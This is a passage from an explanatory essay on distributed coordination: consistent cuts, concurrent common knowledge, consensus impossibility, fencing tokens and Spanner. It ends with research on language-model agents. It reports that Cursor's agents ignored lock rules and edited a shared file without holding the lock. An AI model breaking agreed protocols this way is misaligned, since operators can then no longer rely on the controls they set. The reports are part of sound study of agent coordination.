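Without a common time, a *consistent cut* takes the place of an instant. A cut picks one state from each agent's history. It is consistent if, whenever it includes the receipt of a message, it also includes the sending. If B has received A's message but A has not yet sent it, the cut is inconsistent, because the system could never have been in that condition. A consistent cut may also match no real moment in the run, but no agent can detect this.

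If the agents' states just before they switch form a consistent cut, no message sent after its sender switches can arrive before its receiver switches. An old-format message can still arrive after its receiver switches, because it may already be in transit. If each link delivers messages in order, agents can solve this by sending a marker on every link as they switch. Once B receives A's marker, it knows that no more old-format messages will come from A.

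*Concurrent common knowledge* (Panangaden and Taylor, 1992) describes two protocols that produce consistent cuts on networks that deliver every message but have no limit on the delay. In the first, A sends a message to all its neighbours and then switches. When the message first reaches any other agent, that agent forwards it to its other neighbours and then switches, receiving nothing in between. Anything an agent sends after switching travels behind the protocol's message on the same link, so the receiver has already switched when it arrives.

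The second protocol does not need links that preserve order. A asks the others to prepare. Each stops sending ordinary messages, replies to A and switches. When A has every reply, it switches too and tells the others to resume. With ten agents that all have direct links to one another, this takes 27 messages, compared with 81 for the first protocol. However, the agents cannot send ordinary messages while they wait for A.

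### Concurrent common knowledge

Panangaden and Taylor define a state of knowledge that corresponds to acting along a consistent cut. Any state of an agent may belong to many consistent cuts of the same run. Everyone *concurrently knows* φ, written Eᶜφ, if each agent knows that φ is true at one or more of the consistent cuts that contain its current state. Concurrent common knowledge of φ is then the greatest solution of

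X = Eᶜ(φ and X).

They prove that agents can act along a consistent cut only if they can attain concurrent common knowledge, and that they can act along one if they can attain such knowledge of any new fact. The theorem matches the earlier ones, except that the cut replaces the instant or the time window.

A single message can create concurrent common knowledge of a fact that not every agent knows. Suppose A sends B one message over a link that always delivers, and B never replies. A's state just after sending and B's state just after receiving form a consistent cut, and at that cut it is concurrent common knowledge that B has received the message. But A never knows that B has received it, because as far as A can tell, the message may still be on its way. A knows only that its state belongs to some consistent cut at which B has received the message.

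In this example the agents never have ε-common knowledge that B has received the message, however large ε is. Agents can also have ε-common knowledge without concurrent common knowledge. Suppose A tells B and C to switch, and its messages arrive within ε seconds. B and C also send each other frequent messages that contain nothing about the switch. It is ε-common knowledge that A has sent the instruction. But however long B waits after hearing from A, C may have heard later, and B can then send C a message that arrives before C is ready to switch. Panangaden and Taylor prove that concurrent common knowledge never arises in such a system. So neither switching close together in time nor switching in the right order guarantees the other.

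Timestamped common knowledge at time T implies concurrent common knowledge if the clocks are logical clocks and all of them reach T, because the agents' states at T then form a consistent cut. With other clocks, the implication can fail.

Concurrent common knowledge is not enough to keep copies of data identical when several agents make changes. If B and C each announce a change using the first protocol, some agents may apply B's change first and others C's. Timestamped common knowledge with logical clocks prevents this, because every agent applies the changes in timestamp order. Panangaden and Taylor note that the known protocols for timestamped common knowledge take two rounds of messages and suspend other communication while they run. They suggest using this slower method to decide which agent may make changes, and the faster one for the changes themselves. A shared log also puts all changes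 into a single order, whoever makes them.

### When logical clocks can replace synchronised ones

Neiger and Toueg (1993), in *Simulating synchronized clocks and common knowledge in distributed systems*, identify a large class of problems that agents can solve by using logical clocks as if they were perfectly synchronised. For a protocol that is correct with synchronised clocks, the substitution is safe under three conditions:

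- Each agent's logical clock only moves forward and eventually passes every reading, and every message arrives at a later reading than the one at which its sender sent it.
- The protocol is correct with synchronised clocks however long messages take.
- Success depends only on the agents' histories. If one run is a success, so is every other run in which each agent has the same history.

To see why these conditions are enough, we can take any run with logical clocks and move each event to the true time that equals its clock reading. The first condition ensures that no message arrives before it is sent, so the result is a possible run with synchronised clocks. The second ensures that the protocol succeeds in that run. Each agent's history is the same in both runs, so the third ensures that the protocol also succeeded in the original run.

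The third condition determines which versions of the switching task qualify. A version that requires every agent to handle entry 813 in the new format qualifies, because meeting that requirement depends only on the agents' histories. The condition rules out requiring that no two agents ever use different formats at the same moment, or that all agents switch within five seconds, because moving events in time can change whether these requirements are met without changing any agent's history.

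*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* makes a similar distinction for synchronisers, which make agents work in numbered rounds by holding messages back. With some synchronisers, one agent can finish a round while distant agents are still in an earlier one. According to the notes, this is unacceptable for simultaneous missile launches, but often fine for a computation if only the final result matters. *Logical Synchrony and the bittide Mechanism* (2023) describes a hardware mechanism that uses the same idea. It lets processes on separate machines coordinate as if they were synchronised, with predictable delays in logical time, although their clocks agree only imperfectly.

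Like the auditor described earlier, people outside the system may notice that the agents' copies differ. Suppose a customer sees a new record on A's copy and telephones a colleague, who looks for it on B's copy. B is 40 seconds behind, so the record isn't there. The telephone call bypasses the log. If the customer also passed on A's log position, the colleague could wait until B reached it, but most people and outside systems will not do this.

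### Facts that do not last

A log entry is good evidence about the past. Suppose entry 900 records that B has released a lock, a permission that only one agent may hold at a time. An agent that reads the entry knows that the lock was free at position 900, but not that it is free now, because entry 901, which the agent has not read yet, may give the lock to C.

The same limit applies to snapshots. A stable fact that is true at a consistent cut taken during the run is still true when the snapshot is complete. For example, if agents only move forward through the log and a snapshot shows that all of them have passed entry 812, developers can safely remove the agents' code for the old format. If the snapshot shows that some agent has not passed entry 812, that agent may have passed it since, so developers have to take another snapshot. For a fact that can stop being true, such as "traffic is low",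 even a positive result may be out of date.

Agents can avoid relying on stale facts by adding requests whose outcome depends on their position in the log. B adds the entry "give B the lock if it is free at this position" instead of reading that the lock is free and then taking it. Suppose C adds the same request for itself, and B's request becomes entry 902 and C's becomes entry 903. Every agent that reads both entries concludes that B has the lock and C's request has failed. "B obtained the lock at entry 902" is a stable fact, and B can rely on it as soon as it reads entry 902. Whether B still holds the lock later is another changeable fact.

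### Agreeing on the next entry

Some machine has to decide which entry comes next in the log. If a single machine does this, the log stops when that machine crashes. If several machines share the job, they have to agree on each entry, which is the consensus problem.

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee this agreement in a fully asynchronous system if even one machine may crash. Such a system has no limit on message delays or on how slowly a machine may run, so nobody can tell whether a machine has crashed or is just slow.

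To see why, suppose the machines must choose between B's entry and C's for position 813. A state is undecided if either entry could still be chosen.

1. Some starting state is undecided. If every machine proposes B's entry, B's wins, and if every machine proposes C's, C's wins. Now change the proposals one machine at a time. If no starting state were undecided, changing one machine's proposal would at some point change the winner. But that machine might crash before doing anything, and the others would then choose the same entry whatever it had proposed.
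2. From an undecided state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the state undecided. Otherwise the outcome would depend on the next step of a single machine. The others must be able to decide without that machine, in case it has crashed. If it is only slow, it may then take a step that requires the opposite decision.
3. Repeating the second step for whichever message has waited longest produces a run in which every message arrives, no machine crashes and the machines never decide.

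The theorem rules out a guarantee that the machines will decide, but they can still guarantee that they will never decide differently. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft, which many real systems use, provide this second guarantee. An entry becomes final only when a majority of the machines have stored it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, and a new leader must consult a majority before it proposes anything, so it cannot overturn a final entry. Five machines can keep a log going after two crashes. While messages are too slow, the log may stop growing, but the machines will not disagree about which entries are final.

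Randomised protocols can also avoid the result, because the probability that the machines remain undecided shrinks towards zero. In the switching task, a stalled log delays the switch but doesn't damage any records, so a stall is a serious problem only if the agents have to switch by a deadline.

### Expiring locks and rising numbers

If B crashes while it holds a lock, it never adds an entry to release the lock. The other agents cannot tell whether B has crashed or is only slow, so engineers usually give locks an expiry time. Suppose B asks for a lock that lasts ten seconds. The lock service counts ten seconds from when it grants the lock, and B counts from when it sent the request, which is earlier. If both clocks run at the same rate, B stops using the lock before the service gives it to anyone else. If either clock may run up to 0.1 per cent fast or slow, B can stop after 9.98 seconds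 to be safe.

Synchronised clocks save messages, because B can check its own clock instead of asking the service whether it still holds the lock. But Barbara Liskov points out, in a paper on such uses of these clocks, that no method can guarantee synchronisation, only make it very likely. So it is also very likely, but not certain, that two agents will never hold the lock at the same time.

Expiry can also fail with perfect clocks. Suppose B checks its clock after 9.9 seconds, finds that it still has the lock and sends a write to the storage system. The network delays the write by three seconds. Meanwhile the lock expires, and C obtains it and writes its own data. B's write then arrives and overwrites C's. The same happens if B's machine pauses for three seconds between checking the clock and sending the write.

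Rising token numbers solve this problem, as follows:

1. Each time the service grants the lock, it also issues a number higher than any before it. The log position of the grant will do, so B receives 902 and C later receives 950.
2. An agent includes its number in every read and write that it sends to the storage system.
3. The storage system remembers the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one.

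The storage system rejects B's late write, numbered 902, because it has already received 950 from C. Reads need numbers too. Otherwise C could read the data, B's late write could change it, and C could then write a result based on the old version.

The storage system only has to compare two of these numbers, without checking the time or who currently holds the lock. But the method protects only systems that make this comparison. An agent that sends an email or a payment under an expired lock can still do harm if the receiving system ignores the number.

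Agents can produce rising numbers without solving consensus. *On Latency-Optimal Implementations of the Timestamp Object* (2026) gives a method for *n* agents that takes at most two message delays and works even if one agent crashes. An agent asks all the others to reply, waits for *n* − 2 replies and obtains a base number *t*. The result is *n* × *t* + *i*, where *i* is the agent's own number. With ten agents and a base of 95, agent 3 gets 953. Any request that starts after this one finishes gets a base of at least 96, so its result is at least 960.

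These numbers are not enough to build a log. When an agent reads an entry numbered 953, another agent may have obtained number 947 but not yet written its entry. The reader cannot tell whether to wait for that entry, because the other agent may have crashed. The agents need consensus again to decide that nothing will ever fill position 947.

### Waiting until the uncertainty has passed

Google's Spanner, a database spread over many data centres, uses clocks to keep its order of changes consistent with the order outsiders observe. If one change finishes before another begins in real time, the first always gets the earlier timestamp, even if the only link between them is a telephone call.

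Spanner's clocks do not return a single time. They return an interval that should contain the true time, with satellite receivers and atomic clocks in the data centres to keep it narrow. To make a change, Spanner follows three steps:

1. It chooses a timestamp *s* no earlier than the latest time in the current interval.
2. It waits until the earliest time in the interval is later than *s*, so that *s* has certainly passed.
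3. Only then does it report that the change is complete and let others see it.

Suppose the clock is uncertain by 4 milliseconds either way, and its interval runs from 96 to 104 milliseconds past noon. Spanner chooses 104 as the timestamp, waits about 8 milliseconds until the interval begins after 104, and then announces the change. Anyone who reacts to the announcement does so after 104. Any change they request gets a timestamp at or after the true time of the request, so later than 104.

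When Google described the system in 2012, the uncertainty typically rose from about 1 to 7 milliseconds over 30 seconds, then fell back when machines checked their clocks against the data centre's time servers. Between checks, Spanner allowed for a clock drift of 200 microseconds a second, which adds up to 6 milliseconds over 30 seconds. The remaining 1 millisecond or so came from the delay in reaching the time servers. The average uncertainty was about 4 milliseconds, so a typical wait was about 8. Spanner can copy the change to other machines during the wait, which reduces the extra delay.

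In the switching task, A could timestamp the switch instruction in this way and wait until that time had certainly passed before telling the operators. Any request the operators made after that would come after the switch in the agents' order, so every agent would handle it in the new format. B might still handle the request 40 seconds later than A. The wait makes the order correct for people outside the system, but it does not bring the agents' actions closer together in time.

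The method works only if the true time is always inside the interval. If a clock drifts faster than Spanner's assumed limit, a later change can get an earlier timestamp, and the error will not be visible in the log. Google reported that faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks on its machines, and considered the clocks as trustworthy as the other hardware its software relied on.

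## What is known about deployed AI agents

Developers have described in some detail how agents built on language models share information, and researchers have started to test how well these agents coordinate. Unlike the agents in the theorems, they forget what they have read, misunderstand messages and sometimes fail to follow their instructions.

### Messages between agents from different developers

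The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a common way for agents to exchange messages and track work. Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation. According to the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* page, it is meant for independent agents that different companies may have built and that may not reveal how they work internally.

When one agent sends another a message, the receiver either answers directly or opens a task, which is a record with its own identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". The sender can then ask for the status from time to time, keep open a connection that streams every change, or give the receiver a web address for posting notifications.

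A task's status may include the time when the agent recorded it, but messages have no field for the sending time. Developers who want dated messages have to put the date in the text or in a general field for extra data. Otherwise, messages are undated, and Steiner and Stewart found that common *p*-belief can fail in that case.

The rules about order are stricter and require all agents that follow the same task through a stream to receive the same events in the same order. This resembles a shared log, but the events have no position numbers, and an agent that loses its connection may miss some. When it reconnects, it receives the task's current state, which may not include every message it missed. The ordering rule also applies to each task separately, so it doesn't determine the order of events in different tasks.

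Under the specification, developers should not rely on messages to deliver critical information. An agent must try at least once to deliver each notification, but may give up after repeated failures. If it retries, the same notification may arrive twice, so the receiver should make sure that a repeat has no further effect. These rules don't limit the total delay. By Halpern and Moses's theorems, the protocol alone therefore cannot guarantee that a message will cause agents to switch within any fixed time of one another. Developers would have to guarantee delivery within a known time by other means.

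Some facts about a task are stable. Once it has completed, failed, or been cancelled or rejected, its status is final and it accepts no further messages. But the status "B is working on it" may be out of date by the time A reads it, and a request to cancel may arrive after B has finished.

### Sixteen agents sharing a repository

Coding agents often coordinate through files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The model calls cost just under $20,000. The agents could not send each other messages, and none was in charge.

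The agents shared a repository managed by Git, which stores every version of a set of files. Each agent worked on its own copy. When it finished a task, it fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own and sent the result back. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

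This works much like a request for a lock in a shared log. Git normally accepts an update only if it builds on the newest version in the shared repository, so the updates form a single sequence and a late claim fails. Git dates each change using the clock of the machine that made it, but it does not need these dates to decide which update came first, so a wrong clock does not affect the outcome.

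An agent's copy of the code could be hours out of date, because an agent might fetch the others' changes only at the end of a session. Sessions averaged about 2.7 hours if all 16 agents ran continuously for two weeks. Agents often found that another agent had changed the same code, but Carlini reports that they could resolve these conflicts. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes.

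The method failed when the agents started to compile Linux, which was one large task that they could not divide. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler, and only the rest with the new one. The agents then ran into different bugs, so they could work separately without knowing more about each other's plans.

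### Twenty agents sharing a lock

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had more trouble with locks. In an experiment it described in January 2026, agents recorded what they were doing in a shared file, and each was supposed to hold a lock while editing it. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. In a later account, Cursor adds that more detailed prompts did not help. The agents also rarely used a tool that let them wait for another agent's work.

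Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency, in which agents read the file without a lock, and an agent's edit fails if someone else has changed the file since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting but did not eliminate the confusion.

Two differences probably explain why locks worked better for Carlini. Carlini's agents locked separate tasks, while Cursor's agents competed for a single file. Git also automatically rejected a second claim to the same task, whereas Cursor's agents could edit the file without holding the lock. An agent that holds a lock is supposed to know that nobody else is editing, but it does not know this if others can ignore the lock.

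### How far the theory's assumptions hold

The impossibility theorems also hold for language-model agents, because these agents know less than the ideal agents in the theorems. If the agents' output is partly random but they must never disagree, the two generals proof still applies, with all their random choices treated as fixed in advance.

The positive results are less secure, because they depend on what agents remember, understand and do.

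**Memory.** Each of Carlini's sessions started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept progress files for their successors. Such an agent may know at noon that A has sent the instruction to switch and have forgotten it an hour later, so results that assume agents forget nothing do not apply. Storing the fact where each session will read it before acting solves this. ZipperGen, a system by Bollig and colleagues, does something similar by saving messages, decisions and results in a database and replaying them after a restart.

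The theorems assume that the receiver gets exactly the message that was sent, and that sender and receiver both know what it means. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that agents built on language models usually communicate in ordinary language. The receiver cannot be sure that a message will have the expected form, and the meaning of messages can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any one of them.

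A misread message has much the same effect as a lost one. Suppose 99 per cent of A's messages arrive, and B understands and follows 97 per cent of those. A can then be only about 96 per cent sure that B will switch. Extra copies make the message more likely to arrive, but they don't help if B would misread every copy the same way. Developers can reduce this risk by sending the instruction as structured data, such as a format name and a log position. The Agent2Agent protocol allows this.

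Agents often fail to draw the right conclusions from what they have read, but many protocols require little inference. An agent that switches when it reads entry 812, for example, does not have to work out what the others know about what it knows, because the developers have already done that reasoning.

The theorems assume that the agents know the protocol. B knows that A sends the instruction only if conditions are right, so B learns from the instruction that they are. If A is a language model that sometimes sends the instruction by mistake, B learns only that conditions are probably right. Likewise, A cannot know that B will switch after reading the instruction. The agents may still have common *p*-belief, but their reliability limits how high *p* can be.

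Carlini found that Claude could not tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it. A language model can use a clock only if software puts the reading in its input, and that reading is already old by the time the model acts. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an agent that plays the party game Mafia with people in a group chat and decides for itself when to speak. Its input includes the current time and the time of each message. To imitate human typing, it waits one second per word before posting, and its messages average about 11 words. What others write while it composes and waits does not change what it posts, so its messages are based on information that is, on average, at least about 11 seconds old.

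In the switching task, B's processing time adds to the network delay. If B takes between 2 and 30 seconds to process a message, the uncertainty about timing is 28 seconds even on a perfect network. Developers can avoid most of this uncertainty by letting ordinary software carry out the switch. The language model can judge whether conditions are right, while a simple program reads the log, checks the clock and changes the format.

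### A guarantee that does not depend on the models

Bollig and colleagues make a similar division between language models and ordinary software. The developer writes a single workflow for the whole group of agents, specifying who sends what to whom, in what order, and which agent makes each choice. A call to a language model is a step with an unpredictable result. The method then derives a separate program for each agent and guarantees that the group cannot deadlock, meaning it never reaches a state from which it cannot finish.

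In one example, a planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer. The executor sends its result to an orchestrator, and the reviewer sends its critique there too. If there is a critique, the orchestrator has to read it before the result. If the orchestrator read messages in the order they arrived, it could take the result too early and get stuck. The method prevents this by adding a message in which the planner tells the orchestrator whether to expect a critique. It adds such messages wherever one agent's choice affects what others do next.

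This prevents deadlock because, if a group has not finished, every agent involved in the earliest incomplete step of the workflow has completed all its own earlier steps.

- If the step is a call to a language model, the agent can make the call and continue with whatever comes back.
- If it is a choice, the agent responsible can choose and inform the others.
- If it is a message that the sender has not sent, the sender can send it.
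- If the message is on its way, it is the next one that the receiver will get from that sender, because each channel delivers messages in order.

Bollig and colleagues prove by induction on the structure of the workflow that some agent can always continue, and they have checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

In the switching task, A would make the choice and the method would send it to every other agent. A's language model might be wrong about the conditions, but in any run that finishes, all the agents choose the same format. If every message arrives and every call returns, A's choice and B's receipt of it co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses's theorem then implies that A's choice is event-based common knowledge between A and B. Bollig and colleagues do not make this last inference.

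The proof by Bollig and colleagues gives no upper limit on how long any step takes. B may have to finish a long call to its language model before it reads A's choice, so the agents may switch hours apart. The proof also assumes that every loop ends. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that return too late, or never, to future work on timeouts.

Agents can avoid deadlock and still get the wrong answer. In a small test, language models had to write workflows that divided a calculation among three calculator agents. The software rejected any workflow that broke its rules and allowed up to eight attempts. GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of those workflows gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded on the first attempt, but it wrote an acceptable workflow within eight attempts in every run, and nine of its workflows gave the right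 answer. Three other models never wrote an acceptable workflow.

### Coordination without uncertain timing

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models coordinate when timing is not a problem. Each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. All agents write their messages at the same time, and every message arrives in the next round. These rounds remove the temporal imprecision on which Halpern and Moses's Theorem 8 depends, so any failures must have other causes.

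After a fixed number of rounds, the agents give their final answers. A group succeeds only if all the answers fit together. The main tests used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. The table shows how often groups succeeded with four of the ten models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
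| Exactly one agent becomes leader | 89% | 96% | 86% | 38% |
| Agents pair up until no two unpaired neighbours are left | 75% | 55% | 12% | 30% |
| Neighbours join different groups | 62% | 58% | 5% | 21% |
| A minimal set of coordinators covers every link | 73% | 40% | 22% | 13% |

A shared rule would make some of these tasks easy. If every agent followed the rule "choose 0", the first task would require no messages. To elect a leader, the agents could pass on the alphabetically first name they had heard of, and the agent with that name would become leader. The tests allowed more than enough rounds for this. But the agents had no shared rule, so they first had to agree on one.

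Grötschla and colleagues found that agents had major difficulty coordinating on a strategy. Some groups settled on one too late to carry it out. In others, agents adopted a strategy at the start and never told their neighbours. Agents sometimes helped neighbours resolve conflicts, but they also tended to believe what neighbours told them, including false claims about the network.

Larger groups did worse. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell almost to zero in networks of 100 agents. The individual agents could still have been reliable, because if each of 100 agents independently did its part correctly 97 per cent of the time, the whole group would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. The switching task also requires every agent to succeed if a single agent still using the old format can damage the data.

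All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The results still show that agents can fail to coordinate even when messages arrive exactly on time.

### Agents that serve different parties

Carlini's agents all worked for one operator, and so did Cursor's. An operator can give all its agents the same goal and switching rule, which avoids the problem Morris found with agents that each weigh their own losses. But Cursor's agents broke the rules for locks even though they had no competing interests, so even a single operator needs software that enforces the protocol.

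Agents that communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol may serve different companies. Each agent publishes a description of its skills and supported features, but the description does not include how it decides when to act. One agent cannot assume that another will follow an agreed rule when breaking it would benefit the other agent's owner.

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two agents with separate interests play a version of the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Every second, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each received 3 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other got the lowest payoff. Each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent after a fixed delay.

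Nishimoto and colleagues ran both agents on the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, and gave them the same agreeable, careless and anxious personality. They told the agents to maximise their own reward and mentioned the delay, but did not suggest exploiting it. They ran ten trials for each delay and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds.

With both models, the agents cooperated most when there was no delay. Cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Exploitation, where one agent defects while the other cooperates, followed the opposite pattern, and mutual defection changed little.

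Delay makes defection more attractive because the other agent cannot retaliate at once. If the agents collect their payoffs every second, an agent that defects under a 5-second delay gains about 10 extra points before the other agent responds. In one trial, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its opponent was patient, and defected again.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at longer delays to the agents' tendency to retaliate briefly and then cooperate again. One defection leads to another in a chain when the delay is moderate, but such chains are rarer when the delay is long because each response takes so long. A simple simulation without language models produced the same pattern. Its agents usually copied the opponent's last visible move and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay.

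The design of the experiment may also have contributed to the recovery. Each agent could see only the last 15 seconds of history, so with a 20-second delay, its own defection was no longer visible when the opponent's retaliation arrived. A 60-second trial also leaves little time for a chain of responses that each take 20 seconds. The simulation suggests that the recovery can happen without this forgetting, but only longer trials would show whether it lasts.

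The experiment shows that delay can undermine cooperation between self-interested agents even when they know exactly how long the delay is. It does not test whether ε-common knowledge can replace common knowledge, because the delays were fixed and known to the agents, and a single server clock timestamped every change, which left little uncertainty about timing. The incentives also differ: in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives an agent a higher immediate payoff whatever the other agent does, while in the switching task an agent benefits from using the same format as the others.

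### What researchers have not measured

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents that forecast real events:

- Three agents make independent forecasts, which software then averages.
- Three agents criticise each other's forecasts and revise their own.
- A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers.
- Agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output.
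- Agents revise their forecasts until these are within 5 percentage points of each other, or until three rounds have passed.

All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools. They forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted a pattern of errors for each arrangement, and three of the five predictions were right. But no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 in their main measure of accuracy would take about 350 questions per arrangement.

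Some of these agents decide independently and others in sequence. The study does not show which is better for joint action, because the agents were trying to predict events and none of them gained by matching another's choice.

One of the study's measures is relevant to common *p*-belief, however. It measures an agent's calibration (whether events that it considers 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time) separately from its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The results on common *p*-belief assume that agents calculate probabilities correctly. Suppose switching is worthwhile only if the others are at least 95 per cent likely to switch. An agent that is 99 per cent sure they will, when it should be 90 per cent sure, will switch and, on average, lose. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov measured calibration about events in the world, but agents that act together also need to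 be well calibrated about one another.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a benchmark by Agashe and colleagues that tests language-model agents on the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The agents did well where common knowledge was clear but struggled when they had to reason more about what others were thinking. In Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment, agents described their opponent's personality but did not have to estimate what the opponent believed about them.

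None of these experiments measures ε-common knowledge or common *p*-belief. Developers could estimate both from the records of a running system. For ε, they could compare the times at which each agent acts on an instruction. Even after a thousand runs, the largest gap would be only an estimate, because ε-common knowledge requires a guaranteed limit and a later run might have a longer delay.

For *p*, suppose that in 1,000 runs A sends B the instruction to switch and never gets a reply, and that B switches in 960 of them. If nothing A could observe distinguishes the other 40, A should be 96 per cent sure that B has switched. When B switches, it knows that it has switched and that A sent the instruction. The event "A sent the instruction and B switched" is therefore about 0.96-evident. If A is also right about conditions in at least 96 per cent of those runs, then whenever this event happens,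 the agents have common 0.96-belief that conditions are right.

This calculation shows how confident the agents' information justifies them in being, but a language model may not act accordingly. Researchers could test this by varying how much an agent loses when it switches alone, which changes how sure it must be that the other will switch. An agent that should be 96 per cent sure should switch when the required probability is 90 per cent but not when it is 99 per cent.
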